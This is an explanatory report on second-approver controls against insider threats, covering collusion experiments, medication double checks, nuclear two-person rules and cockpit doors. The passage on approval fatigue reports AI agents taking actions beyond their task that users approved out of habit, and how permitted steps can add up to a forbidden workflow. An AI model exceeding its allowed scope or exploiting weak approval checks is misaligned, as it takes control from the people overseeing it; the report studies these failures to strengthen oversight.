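There is less laboratory evidence on leniency for colluding approvers. Landeo and Spier's race to report harmful acts is still the most relevant result, but their experiment did not involve a requester who needs an approver's consent. In Scientific American's *The Dark Side of Collaboration*, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing. The combined studies did not test this suggestion, though it is a reasonable inference from the finding that dishonesty spreads between partners.

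Leniency works only if people are willing to report. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes a bribery experiment across several countries in which some people acted as monitors. Participants generally regarded reporting a bribe as relatively acceptable, and taking one as worse than offering one. If employees share these views, the main obstacle to reporting may be fear of the consequences, which leniency can reduce. Reporting a close colleague is likely to be harder than approving of reporting in a questionnaire.

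An easier remedy is to ask for a promise. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that people lied less after committing to an oath, but that committing to another person made no difference. An approval screen could ask approvers to declare that they have checked the request and have no stake in it, although those who click "approve" out of habit would probably click through the declaration as well.

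### Students, small stakes and no prison

Most of the bribery experiments used students, and the sums were small. Participants in Munich earned an average of €14.37 for up to 90 minutes. An official who delivered the favour for a bribe of 5 units earned 55 cents more than in a round without bribery. Nobody risked a job, a criminal record or prison, and officials were anonymous to the briber and to each other. In real organisations, larger rewards would increase the temptation and penalties would reduce it, so the experiments cannot show how often real approvers would collude.

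Groups lied much less in field studies, where they took about 13% of the extra money, than in the laboratory, where they took 47%. The online figure, about 38%, was not clearly different from the laboratory one. Leib and colleagues suggest that people who sign up for laboratory or online studies may care more about earning money than people whom a researcher approaches in the field. But most of the field studies used the same artificial tasks. Only two versions involved everyday behaviour, with pairs of restaurant diners receiving too much change and choosing whether to return it.

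Many experiments also avoid words such as "bribe" and "official". Schikora cites earlier work in which the wording had no significant effect. But in *When and Why Contexts Predict Unethical Behavior*, participants attempted bribery 31% of the time when the game used a familiar context and 42% when it used neutral wording. Staff who recognise a request as a bribe may behave better than participants who see only a game about transfers.

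In 73% of the experimental conditions that Leib and colleagues analysed, lying harmed only the researchers, who had to pay out more. An approver can picture a victim when asked to approve the theft of a customer's savings, but may find that as hard as the students did when the request is for access to a database.

Only one of the 21 tasks in that analysis closely resembles a requester asking for approval. In it, the first player claims to have rolled a particular number and can offer the second player money. The second player checks whether the claim is true and decides whether to approve it, and neither earns anything without approval. The task had been tried once, with 144 pairs, each with a single approver.

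## Studies of whether second checkers catch errors

An insider needs no accomplice if the approver consents without looking. In the probability model, m is the chance that an honest approver misses a bad request, set at 30% for illustration. The best measurements of this chance come from medicine. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, and researchers can test these checks by planting errors or by comparing what a patient received with what the doctor ordered.

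### Two planted errors

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to a single or a double check while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers planted a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. With a single check, 54% noticed the vial and 9% noticed the dose. With a double check, all noticed the vial but only 33% noticed the dose, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' guide *Independent Double Checks*.

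*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) explains why the dose was harder to catch. A nurse could find the wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription. But the prescription itself contained the wrong dose, so a nurse had to know enough to doubt it. Similarly, an approver who compares a request with its support ticket will find a mistyped account number, but won't learn that the ticket describes work nobody needs.

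The trial probably overstates the benefit of the second nurse. The double-check group gave insulin, for which hospital policy required two nurses, while the single-check group gave the sedative midazolam. Nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not a second nurse checks. The groups were also small. Seven of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose in the double-check group, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group. In some pairs the second nurse made things worse by rushing the first or wrongly reassuring a colleague who had noticed something odd.

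### What nurses do on the ward

Simulations show what nurses can do when researchers are testing them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, summarises a study of ordinary work at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and set out the steps in a flow chart.

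Nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, two nurses checked the dose but one told the other something about what to expect. For the remaining 6.5%, they left the check incomplete or skipped it.

A reviewer then compared each dose with the child's medication chart, without knowing which doses two nurses had checked. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Most were minor, though about one double-checked dose in nine contained errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 35% lower and 21% higher. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses did so few of them.

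Double-checking was associated with fewer errors on doses for which it was optional. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of these 1,577 doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check compared with 37 without it. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. A check that someone requests because they are unsure may be more useful than one required by a rule. An organisation can't rely on optional checks against insiders, who won't volunteer for extra scrutiny, but it can let an approver who has doubts call in a colleague.

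### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second person works out the answer without seeing the first. For example, a second nurse reads the prescription and calculates the dose before comparing it with the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the second person sees or hears the first answer beforehand. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Because people tend to see what they expect, the colleague may then read five units even if the syringe holds a different amount.

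Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% required independent checks but only 26% said how to do a check or why independence mattered. One medication safety officer told them that nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

With most approval screens, the approver starts by reading the requester's account. The check would be more independent if the approver looked up the incident and decided what access the repair needs before opening the request to see whether it matches.

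Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that independence means different things for different tasks. Two people can calculate a dose separately. Comparing two labels is harder to do independently, because reading the first label primes the checker for the second. Judging whether a prescription makes sense depends mostly on knowledge and a quiet place to think. They also cite an experiment in which a checklist question meant to provoke critical thinking did not help nurses find errors in clinical decisions. They suggest giving such judgements their own time or place. An organisation could similarly ask one approver to verify the details of a request and another to consider only whether the action is necessary.

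Experiments favour independent checking. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

Westbrook also led a 2026 trial that compared independent double checks with single checks. Each of 41 pairs of nurses did both kinds of check during a two-hour simulation. Single nurses caught 66% of the planted errors and pairs caught 78%. The table's last column shows what two people would catch if each did as well as a single checker and their misses were unrelated.

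| Errors to find | One checker | Two checkers | Two checkers with unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial (Douglass and colleagues) | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Wrong dose (Douglass and colleagues) | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Various planted errors (2026 trial) | 66% | 78% | 89% |

The pairs in the earlier trial did better than the independence formula predicts, perhaps because they were handling insulin. The 2026 trial is the fairer comparison because the same nurses worked under both conditions, and adding a second checker removed only about a third of the misses. That corresponds to a dependence of about 50% in THERP, the method for estimating dependence between human errors, whose developers labelled that level "high".

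Some of this dependence may come from errors that were hard for anyone to see, but part of it was reduced effort. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Researchers here measured the kind of shirking that was assumed in the guard models. The second check brought no clear benefit for these nurses, as pairs caught 67% of errors and single checkers 73%. Among more experienced nurses, single checkers caught 63% and pairs 83%.

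The nurse who went first had the same role as the requester, so an honest engineer may also prepare a request less carefully when others will review it. Checking independently also added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and most of the nurses thought it unworkable on a busy ward.

### The wider evidence

Reviews of the older research found little reason for confidence in second checkers. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) covers 13 hospital studies, only three of them good. Two of those three measured the effect on errors. One found fewer errors with double-checking, and the other was the insulin trial, whose result for the wrong dose could have been chance. No study measured harm to patients. In one weaker trial, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched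 the records for errors by nurses who worked alone, a difference that would make double-checking look better than it was.

Evidence from other industries is even scarcer. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None showed that two people detected errors better than one.

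ISMP is more optimistic, citing two pharmacy studies in which a second check caught 95% of errors. It calculates that such a check would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. That is far better than anything nurses achieved on the ward. One of Halligan and colleagues' respondents thought independent checking came more naturally to pharmacy staff, who do it routinely. Even so, ISMP recommends double checks only for a few high-risk tasks, because staff who must do too many do them badly.

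Some hospitals have stopped requiring double checks. Westbrook describes a US children's intensive-care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and then monitored 4,417 children over 40 months. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. There was no comparison unit, so other improvements could have hidden a small harm, but if second checks had been preventing many errors, ending the requirement should have made them noticeably more common. A British study registered with ISRCTN, a registry of health research, is designed to find out whether a scheme for cutting back on routine double-checking is practical and acceptable on hospital wards. It is meant to prepare for a full randomised trial.

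### Time, rank and volume

Checks can fail badly in an emergency. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still passed it. The study did not include the same scenarios at a calmer pace, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from haste.

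Staff also skip parts of the check. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, completed a median of one of the check's seven items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses don't follow the rules, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers, along with a belief that the check isn't needed.

The effect of a checker's rank is harder to measure. Hospital staff interviewed for Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) described deferring to authority, and ISMP notes that one person can easily talk another out of a suspicion. The same could happen when a junior engineer has to approve a director's request. But these accounts come from interviews and analyses of failures, which don't show how many errors a more senior checker would have stopped.

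The number of requests limits how carefully an approver can check each one. At the Sydney hospital, a double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which Halligan and colleagues note would amount to 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. An approver who spent that long on each of 40 daily requests would need more than four hours. But volume doesn't always reduce accuracy. In one of the pharmacy studies that ISMP cites, neither workload nor time on shift affected the 95% detection rate, and McMullan and colleagues found no effect of interruptions in the rail simulation.

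Specific prompts may help checkers more than appeals for vigilance. ISMP reports an experiment in which a second nurse used a checklist to catch drugs meant for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity. An approval screen could likewise prompt approvers to check that the destination account matches the one on file, instead of just prompting them for approval.

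### Approval fatigue in software

Software companies record when someone approves a code change, but the delay before approval is a poor measure of how carefully the approver read it. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites a case study at Google in which the median approval took under four hours. A reviewer might spend that time studying the change, or doing something else before approving it within seconds. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology start-up, notes that the time from opening a change to its first approval also includes time when the author is still writing it.

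More direct evidence comes from people who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer and ask permission for some of their actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the action went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For instance, a short command to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The sample consists of reported problems, so it can't show how often people approve bad requests.

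Fatigue alone does not explain careless approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do freely and what it had to ask about. The agent carried out 148 actions beyond its task, and participants had approved 133 of them. They saw fewer prompts for such actions than the other groups, yet approved a larger share. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, although the groups did not see the same prompts.

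*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The practitioners were approving help with their own work, which gave them a reason to say yes. An approver reviewing a colleague's request has less to gain but knows less about what the colleague is trying to do.

### Accidents and attacks

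The errors in the medical studies were accidents or imitations of accidents, not designed to get past a particular nurse, whereas an insider can choose a request that looks ordinary. If half of all errors were like the wrong vial in the insulin trial and half like the wrong dose, pairs of nurses would catch about 67% of them. An insider who knew this would use only errors like the wrong dose, and the pairs would catch 33%. The insider can also wait for a busy shift, or for an approver who trusts them.

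Sometimes a request contains nothing wrong for a second checker to notice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an AI agent's action may lie outside the action itself. The same is true of the steps taken by the bank cashier who changed a customer's address, issued a card and changed the address back. Unless the system showed the three steps together, a second employee could have checked each one correctly and approved them all.

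Malicious requests are also much rarer than planted errors. The nurses in the 2026 trial had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, and would soon have learned to expect them. An approver may go years without seeing an attempted theft, and probably looks less carefully as a result. For all these reasons, the detection rates from medicine are more likely to overstate than understate what approvers would catch.

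However, a second person may also deter thefts, and such figures do not include thefts that were deterred. All 82 trusts in Halligan and colleagues' study required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, partly to prevent staff from diverting them. A nurse who expects a colleague to watch may leave the morphine alone, but will be harder to deter after seeing that colleagues usually sign without looking.

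Organisations that send approvers test requests should therefore have someone design them to be approved. Requests with obvious mistakes would measure how well approvers catch accidental errors, and could make a weak defence against insiders look strong.

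## Nuclear weapons and the two-person rule

The US Air Force has built its two-person rule for nuclear missiles into locks, switches and codes. This makes the rule much harder to skip than a nurse's double check, since a nurse who skips the check can usually still give the drug. These measures are meant to stop one officer, or even several crews acting together, from launching missiles without an order. But they don't restrain the president, who can give that order alone.

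### From the order to the launch

The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles, called Minuteman, in underground silos. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers, and each crew works in its own underground control centre. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a launch order reaches the crews as an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the attack plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.

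The officers first check that the order is genuine. They take a sealed card called an authenticator from a safe with two locks, only one of which each officer can open. Both officers compare the card's code with the one in the message. If the codes match, they enter the plan's number into the launch computer and unlock the missiles. At the set time they turn two launch keys together. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who overpowered the other still couldn't launch alone.

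Each crew casts one vote by turning its keys, and the missiles launch after two of the five crews vote. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could therefore refuse without preventing a launch. This requires the six to make up three whole crews. Four officers from four different crews could prevent a launch by refusing, because both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast its vote.

Requiring all five votes would give better protection against conspirators, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by destroying one control centre. According to Cold War accounts of the Minuteman system, even a single crew's vote started a timer, and the missiles would launch when it ran out unless another crew sent a command to stop them. A lone surviving crew could therefore retaliate. But the system counted silence from the other centres as consent, whereas AWS counts an approver's silence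 as a rejection.

Knight-Boyle reports that on submarines, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key needed to fire. A launch reportedly requires four people. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived, compared with as little as two minutes for those in silos.

### Codes that the crew does not have

Four colluding officers could supply the two votes only if they were on duty together and paired with each other. If ten officers were on duty, including the four conspirators, and the roster paired people at random, the four would make up two complete crews only about 5% of the time (3/9 × 1/7). Collusion would be much easier if officers chose their own partners and stayed with them.

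Even if all ten officers conspired, they could not launch without the unlocking codes, which arrive with the order. A device called a *permissive action link* prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

The earliest permissive action links were little more than combination locks. In some, the combination could be divided between two people so neither knew all of it. President John F. Kennedy ordered the devices for US nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, amid concern that allied forces or a renegade commander might use the weapons without permission. Later models have codes of up to 12 digits and limit the number of wrong guesses. A thief allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right.

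The code is useful only if the crew doesn't know it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, said the Air Force had set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros because it feared the real codes might be unavailable in a war. According to Blair, launch checklists told crews to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Both accounts could be true, since the Air Force could have set the code to zeros without anyone using it. If Blair was right, two colluding crews in those years would already have known the code meant to stop them.

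The Navy took longer to adopt coded locks. Knight-Boyle notes that submarine crews could technically launch without outside codes until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded device to all submarine-launched missiles. Until then, protection against a colluding crew depended on how many people the conspirators would have to recruit.

### Vetting the people

The Defense Department also tries to keep unreliable people away from the weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers launch officers, people who maintain or guard the weapons, and others with similar access. Before certifying someone, an official reviews their background investigation, medical history and work record, and interviews them. After certification, staff have to report anything that could affect their own reliability, such as a new medication, and supervisors and colleagues have to report worrying behaviour.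 A commander can remove the person from nuclear duties temporarily or permanently.

Screening can identify a risky officer before any attempt, which the locks cannot do. But the people who know most about an officer's debts or drinking are often friends, who may not report them because they don't want to end that officer's career.

| Layer | Insider case it addresses | What could still defeat it |
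|---|---|---|
| Two-lock safe and separated keys | One malicious or coerced officer | Both members of a crew acting together |
| Votes from two crews | One colluding crew | Two colluding crews |
| Codes sent with the order | Any number of colluding crews | Someone who can issue an order or obtain the codes |
| Personnel Reliability Program | Someone whose reliability is declining | Concealment, or colleagues who stay silent |

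### Authority given in advance

During the Cold War, presidents also provided for emergency access by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to contact the White House, a practice called predelegation. Knight-Boyle traces it to 1956, when President Dwight Eisenhower let air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions for responding to major attacks.

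In 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Some standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson revised these orders in 1968 after all the advisers at a meeting recommended it.

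Later governments gradually withdrew the advance authority, which returned the decision to one person. The last formal case appears to have ended in 1992. Better warning and communications had made advance authority less necessary, and General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials came to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

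### The president acts alone

A military aide carrying a briefcase, known as the football, accompanies the president everywhere. The briefcase contains a list of prepared attack options and equipment for communicating with the military. To order a launch, the president chooses an option, calls a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon, and reads out a code from a card. The code proves only that the caller is the president. The centre could then send the order to launch crews within about a minute.

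According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress or military leaders, and neither can overrule the order. The law article *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) also notes that no "second vote" is needed. The policy that gave the president this decision dates from 1948, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but its main justification came from the Cold War. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and those from submarines in half that time. After allowing for detection and launch, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

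Major Harold Hering raised this gap in late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president. Hering was training as a Minuteman launch officer and asked how he could tell that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course and later moved to discharge him. At a hearing, it argued that launch officers did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The hearing board recommended his discharge, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

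Hering had identified a limit of the two-person rule. Launch officers check whether an order is authentic, and a reckless president's order would pass that check. Knight-Boyle adds that officers in an underground centre would know almost nothing about why the president had given it. Adding more crews would not help, since they would all be checking the same order, which is a common cause in the probability model.

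Senior officers know more and could object. Kehler said that if a president called without warning to order an attack, he would ask what was happening and bring in other officials. Members of the armed forces must refuse illegal orders but face severe punishment for refusing legal ones. The Congressional Research Service considers legal doubts more likely to lead to discussion and changes to the order than to a refusal.

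Some officials have tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, gave officers similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle observes that officers would not have been obliged to follow either instruction. Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, but not the chain of command.

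### Whether to require a second approver

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president, because an attack seems to be under way, from cases in which the president wakes the military. The argument for requiring a second approver is much stronger when the president wakes the military, since nobody has detected an attack and there is time to consult. Most proposals for a second approver therefore apply only to a first strike.

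Proposals to check the president's authority to order a nuclear strike differ in whom they would involve. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would require approval from Congress. The Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025, as described by Rep. Scott Peters's office, would instead require the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that the strike was valid and legal. In 2017, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defence secretary certify that the order was valid and the attorney general certify that it was legal.

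The war with Iran in 2026 made these proposals more urgent. *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, 2026) presented Peters's bill as a way to stop a president from using nuclear weapons against Iran without consulting Congress. The following month, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that the war had increased the risk that a president would unwisely decide to use nuclear weapons.

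Any exception for retaliation needs a definition of an attack. An amendment to the annual defence bill from Sen. Markey's office (2025) would allow a first strike only if Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike in that war. It defines a first strike as one launched before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Read literally, this definition could include a launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. Peters's bill has an exception for launching on warning. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters accepts that some critics will think the bill restricts the president too much and others will think the exception weakens it too much, and calls both points valid.

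The exception matters because warnings can be wrong. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message. The military had detected no missile. Its system compares data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from ground radars, which track the missile in flight. Sensors that use different physical principles are less likely to fail for the same reason. But the radars may not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and a president might decide before then. A defence secretary who had seen only the same satellite warning would add little protection against a false alarm.

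Knight-Boyle argues that giving a second official a veto would probably be unconstitutional, and undemocratic if that official were unelected. Opponents also warn that the official might be dead or unreachable in a crisis, or might disagree with the president, leaving the country unable to respond. Naming several alternates would reduce the risk that no one is available. An exception for retaliation would reduce the risks from both absence and disagreement, though officials might then argue about whether the exception applied.

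Independence is harder to secure. The president appoints the defence secretary and the attorney general and can dismiss them, so neither is well placed to refuse. A president who expected a refusal could replace the official beforehand. Congress is more independent, but seeking its approval would take longer and might warn the enemy. A small group of congressional leaders from both parties might be a compromise, though it would face constitutional objections too.

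In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Even so, she concludes that sole authority may be the best way to control nuclear weapons as long as they exist, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. Her objections are convincing for retaliation under attack, but less so for a first strike in peacetime, when a delay of several hours would usually do little harm compared with a mistaken launch.

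### More than two people in India and Russia

India gives the decision to a group. Under arrangements its government announced in January 2003, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A separate Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the decisions.

India's stated policy of not using nuclear weapons first makes a collective decision easier, because its leaders do not need to prepare for a rapid first strike. But the government has not explained how the Political Council would vote, or whether a prime minister could overrule it. The other members are thought to be senior ministers, who generally owe their posts to the prime minister, so the council may provide less independent judgement than its size suggests.

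In his 2004 reply to Sagan about guard forces, Bunn mentioned that the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons used a three-man rule, but he gave no details or source. One possible advantage is that an armed guard who turned traitor might be able to overpower one colleague but would find it harder to overpower two.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

US launch officers have broken rules together on a large scale, though not the rules on launching missiles. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test on missile systems. Some had texted the answers to colleagues. Investigators came across the cheating while looking into suspected drug possession.

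By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. Some had cheated, and others had known and said nothing. If the base had paired its officers at random, both members of a crew would have been implicated about 23% of the time. In a squadron with five crews on duty, the chance that at least two crews had two implicated officers would have been about one in three.

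The cheating is better evidence about whether officers report each other than about whether they would launch a missile without authorisation. Sharing test answers helped the officers' careers and had no obvious victim, which the experiments on joint lying suggest makes dishonesty more tempting. An unauthorised launch could kill millions of people. But the Personnel Reliability Program depends on colleagues speaking up, and dozens of people it had certified kept the cheating secret until an unrelated investigation exposed it.

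Air Force investigators blamed a culture that demanded perfection. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that they needed 100% for promotion because commanders used the scores to compare them, so everyone faced the same pressure at the same time. Near-perfect scores across the force should have made commanders suspicious, just as an approver who never rejects a request should. When the Air Force retested its launch officers after discovering the cheating, about 96% passed, so most apparently knew the material well enough to pass without cheating. The Air Force later removed nine officers at the base from their commands, and the commander of the missile wing resigned.

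### Six warheads from Minot

The other case involved honest mistakes. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared to send 12 cruise missiles, mounted in two sets of six, to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but one set still had its six nuclear warheads.

According to the Air Force's investigation, staff had changed which missiles were to go but had not updated the schedule the handlers were using. Several checks should have caught the mistake. The team in the storage area did not inspect the missiles properly, and the team that towed them away did not verify what they carried. The munitions control centre did not look up the missiles' status in its database. Before take-off, a navigator inspected only the set under one wing, which was the set with dummy warheads.

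If each of these four checks had independently missed 10% of such mistakes, all four would have missed only one in 10,000. But each team had reason to believe that an earlier one had already looked, and all of them expected the missiles to be harmless. A 2008 Defense Science Board review found deeper causes, including a long decline in attention to nuclear work and storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together.

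The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale, in Louisiana, the next day. It waited there for hours until a local munitions crew, which had taken no part in the earlier checks, noticed that some of the missiles looked different. For about 36 hours, nobody had known that the warheads were missing or given them the special protection that nuclear weapons require.

The Air Force withdrew the nuclear certification of about 65 people and relieved several commanders. It said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, and the warheads' locks and other safety devices would have protected against an accidental one. But a dishonest airman who knew how carelessly colleagues checked the missiles might have got a warhead out of storage without recruiting an accomplice.

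### What the absence of a launch can show

No one is publicly known to have launched a US nuclear weapon without authority. The first Minuteman missiles went on alert in 1962, so the land-based force has a record of about 64 years. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because even with a 1% chance of an unauthorised launch every year, which would be intolerably high, there would have been a 53% chance of getting through 64 years without one.

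The record also can't show which safeguard, if any, prevented an unauthorised launch. Two-person crews, coded locks and personnel screening operated together for much of this period, and few people may ever have wanted to launch a missile. If nobody tried, the two-person rule was never tested. There was no known unauthorised launch of a submarine missile before the Navy had coded locks on all of them, and there has been none since, so comparing the two periods can't show whether the locks removed a serious danger.

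## Aviation and the locked cockpit door

Nobody is known to have attempted an unauthorised nuclear launch, but several airline pilots have deliberately crashed aircraft with passengers on board. Some were alone in a locked cockpit and others had a colleague beside them, so these crashes give some evidence of what a second person's presence can prevent.

The cockpit door works like an approval system. A crew member outside asks to come in, and the pilots inside agree or refuse. Unlocking the door overrides the lock that normally keeps hijackers out.

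### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit while the plane was cruising at 38,000 feet. Within half a minute, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting.

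About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside used the keypad to ask for entry. The co-pilot ignored the request, four calls on the cabin intercom, repeated knocking, and radio calls from civilian and military controllers. Near the end, people outside struck the door violently, but it held. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing everyone on board.

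The co-pilot may have rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning, when he repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet during the four and a half minutes the captain was out of the cockpit. These selections did not affect the plane's path because of the mode the autopilot was in, and the co-pilot restored a normal setting before the captain returned.

Medical screening had not kept him off the flight. He had recovered from severe depression in 2009, and a relapse would have invalidated his medical certificate. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis. Several doctors signed him off work, but he did not send the airline all of their sick notes, and none of the doctors alerted the airline or the authorities. The BEA suggests that he feared losing his licence and income, and that German rules did not make clear when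 a doctor could break a patient's confidence. Like the Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear staff, the system relied on people to report problems when they had reasons not to.

### The keypad and the switch

The A320's cockpit door is bulletproof, and three electric locks hold it shut. Crew outside have a keypad, while the pilots have a switch between their seats and a video screen that shows who is at the door.

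| What the person outside enters | What the pilot inside does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal code | Nothing | A buzzer sounds for one second and the door stays locked |
| Emergency code | Nothing for 15 seconds | The door unlocks for five seconds |
| Either code | Holds the switch at UNLOCK | The door unlocks at once |
| Either code | Moves the switch to LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for five minutes |

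Unlike a request in AWS's approval system, an emergency code request is granted if nobody responds, because the pilots may be unconscious. But a pilot who is awake can always refuse by selecting LOCK, even before anyone touches the keypad, and each new selection starts another five-minute lockout. The captain on the Germanwings flight in effect needed approval from one person, the same person he needed to stop.

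The cockpit recorder picked up only one short buzz during the descent, most probably from the normal code. The BEA could not identify the sound of the switch, so the recording does not show when the co-pilot selected LOCK or how often. The plane crashed six minutes and 35 seconds after the buzz. If the co-pilot had selected LOCK when the buzz sounded and never again, the emergency code could have opened the door about 80 seconds before impact, but he could have prevented this by selecting LOCK once more.

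### Keeping hijackers out and letting colleagues in

Governments required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. International standards require a door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock and unlock from their seat. The designers provided for pilots who collapsed, but the BEA found that nobody had fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. It concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides".

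If pilots could not refuse the emergency code, hijackers could get in by threatening a flight attendant who knew it. Most ways of letting a colleague overrule a murderous pilot would also help a hijacker who could coerce that colleague. The BEA considered a fingerprint reader for the flight crew and a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit, but a hijacker could force the pilot to use either. It also considered moving the door behind the front toilet so that pilots would not have to enter the cabin, but passengers would lose that toilet. The BEA recommended none of these changes because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater danger.

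An incident on a JetBlue flight in 2012 shows another drawback of guaranteeing pilots entry. The captain became incoherent after take-off from New York and left the cockpit, and the first officer called in an off-duty captain to help. When the original captain tried to return using his code, the door stayed locked and passengers restrained him. A fingerprint reader that always admitted the flight crew would have let him back in.

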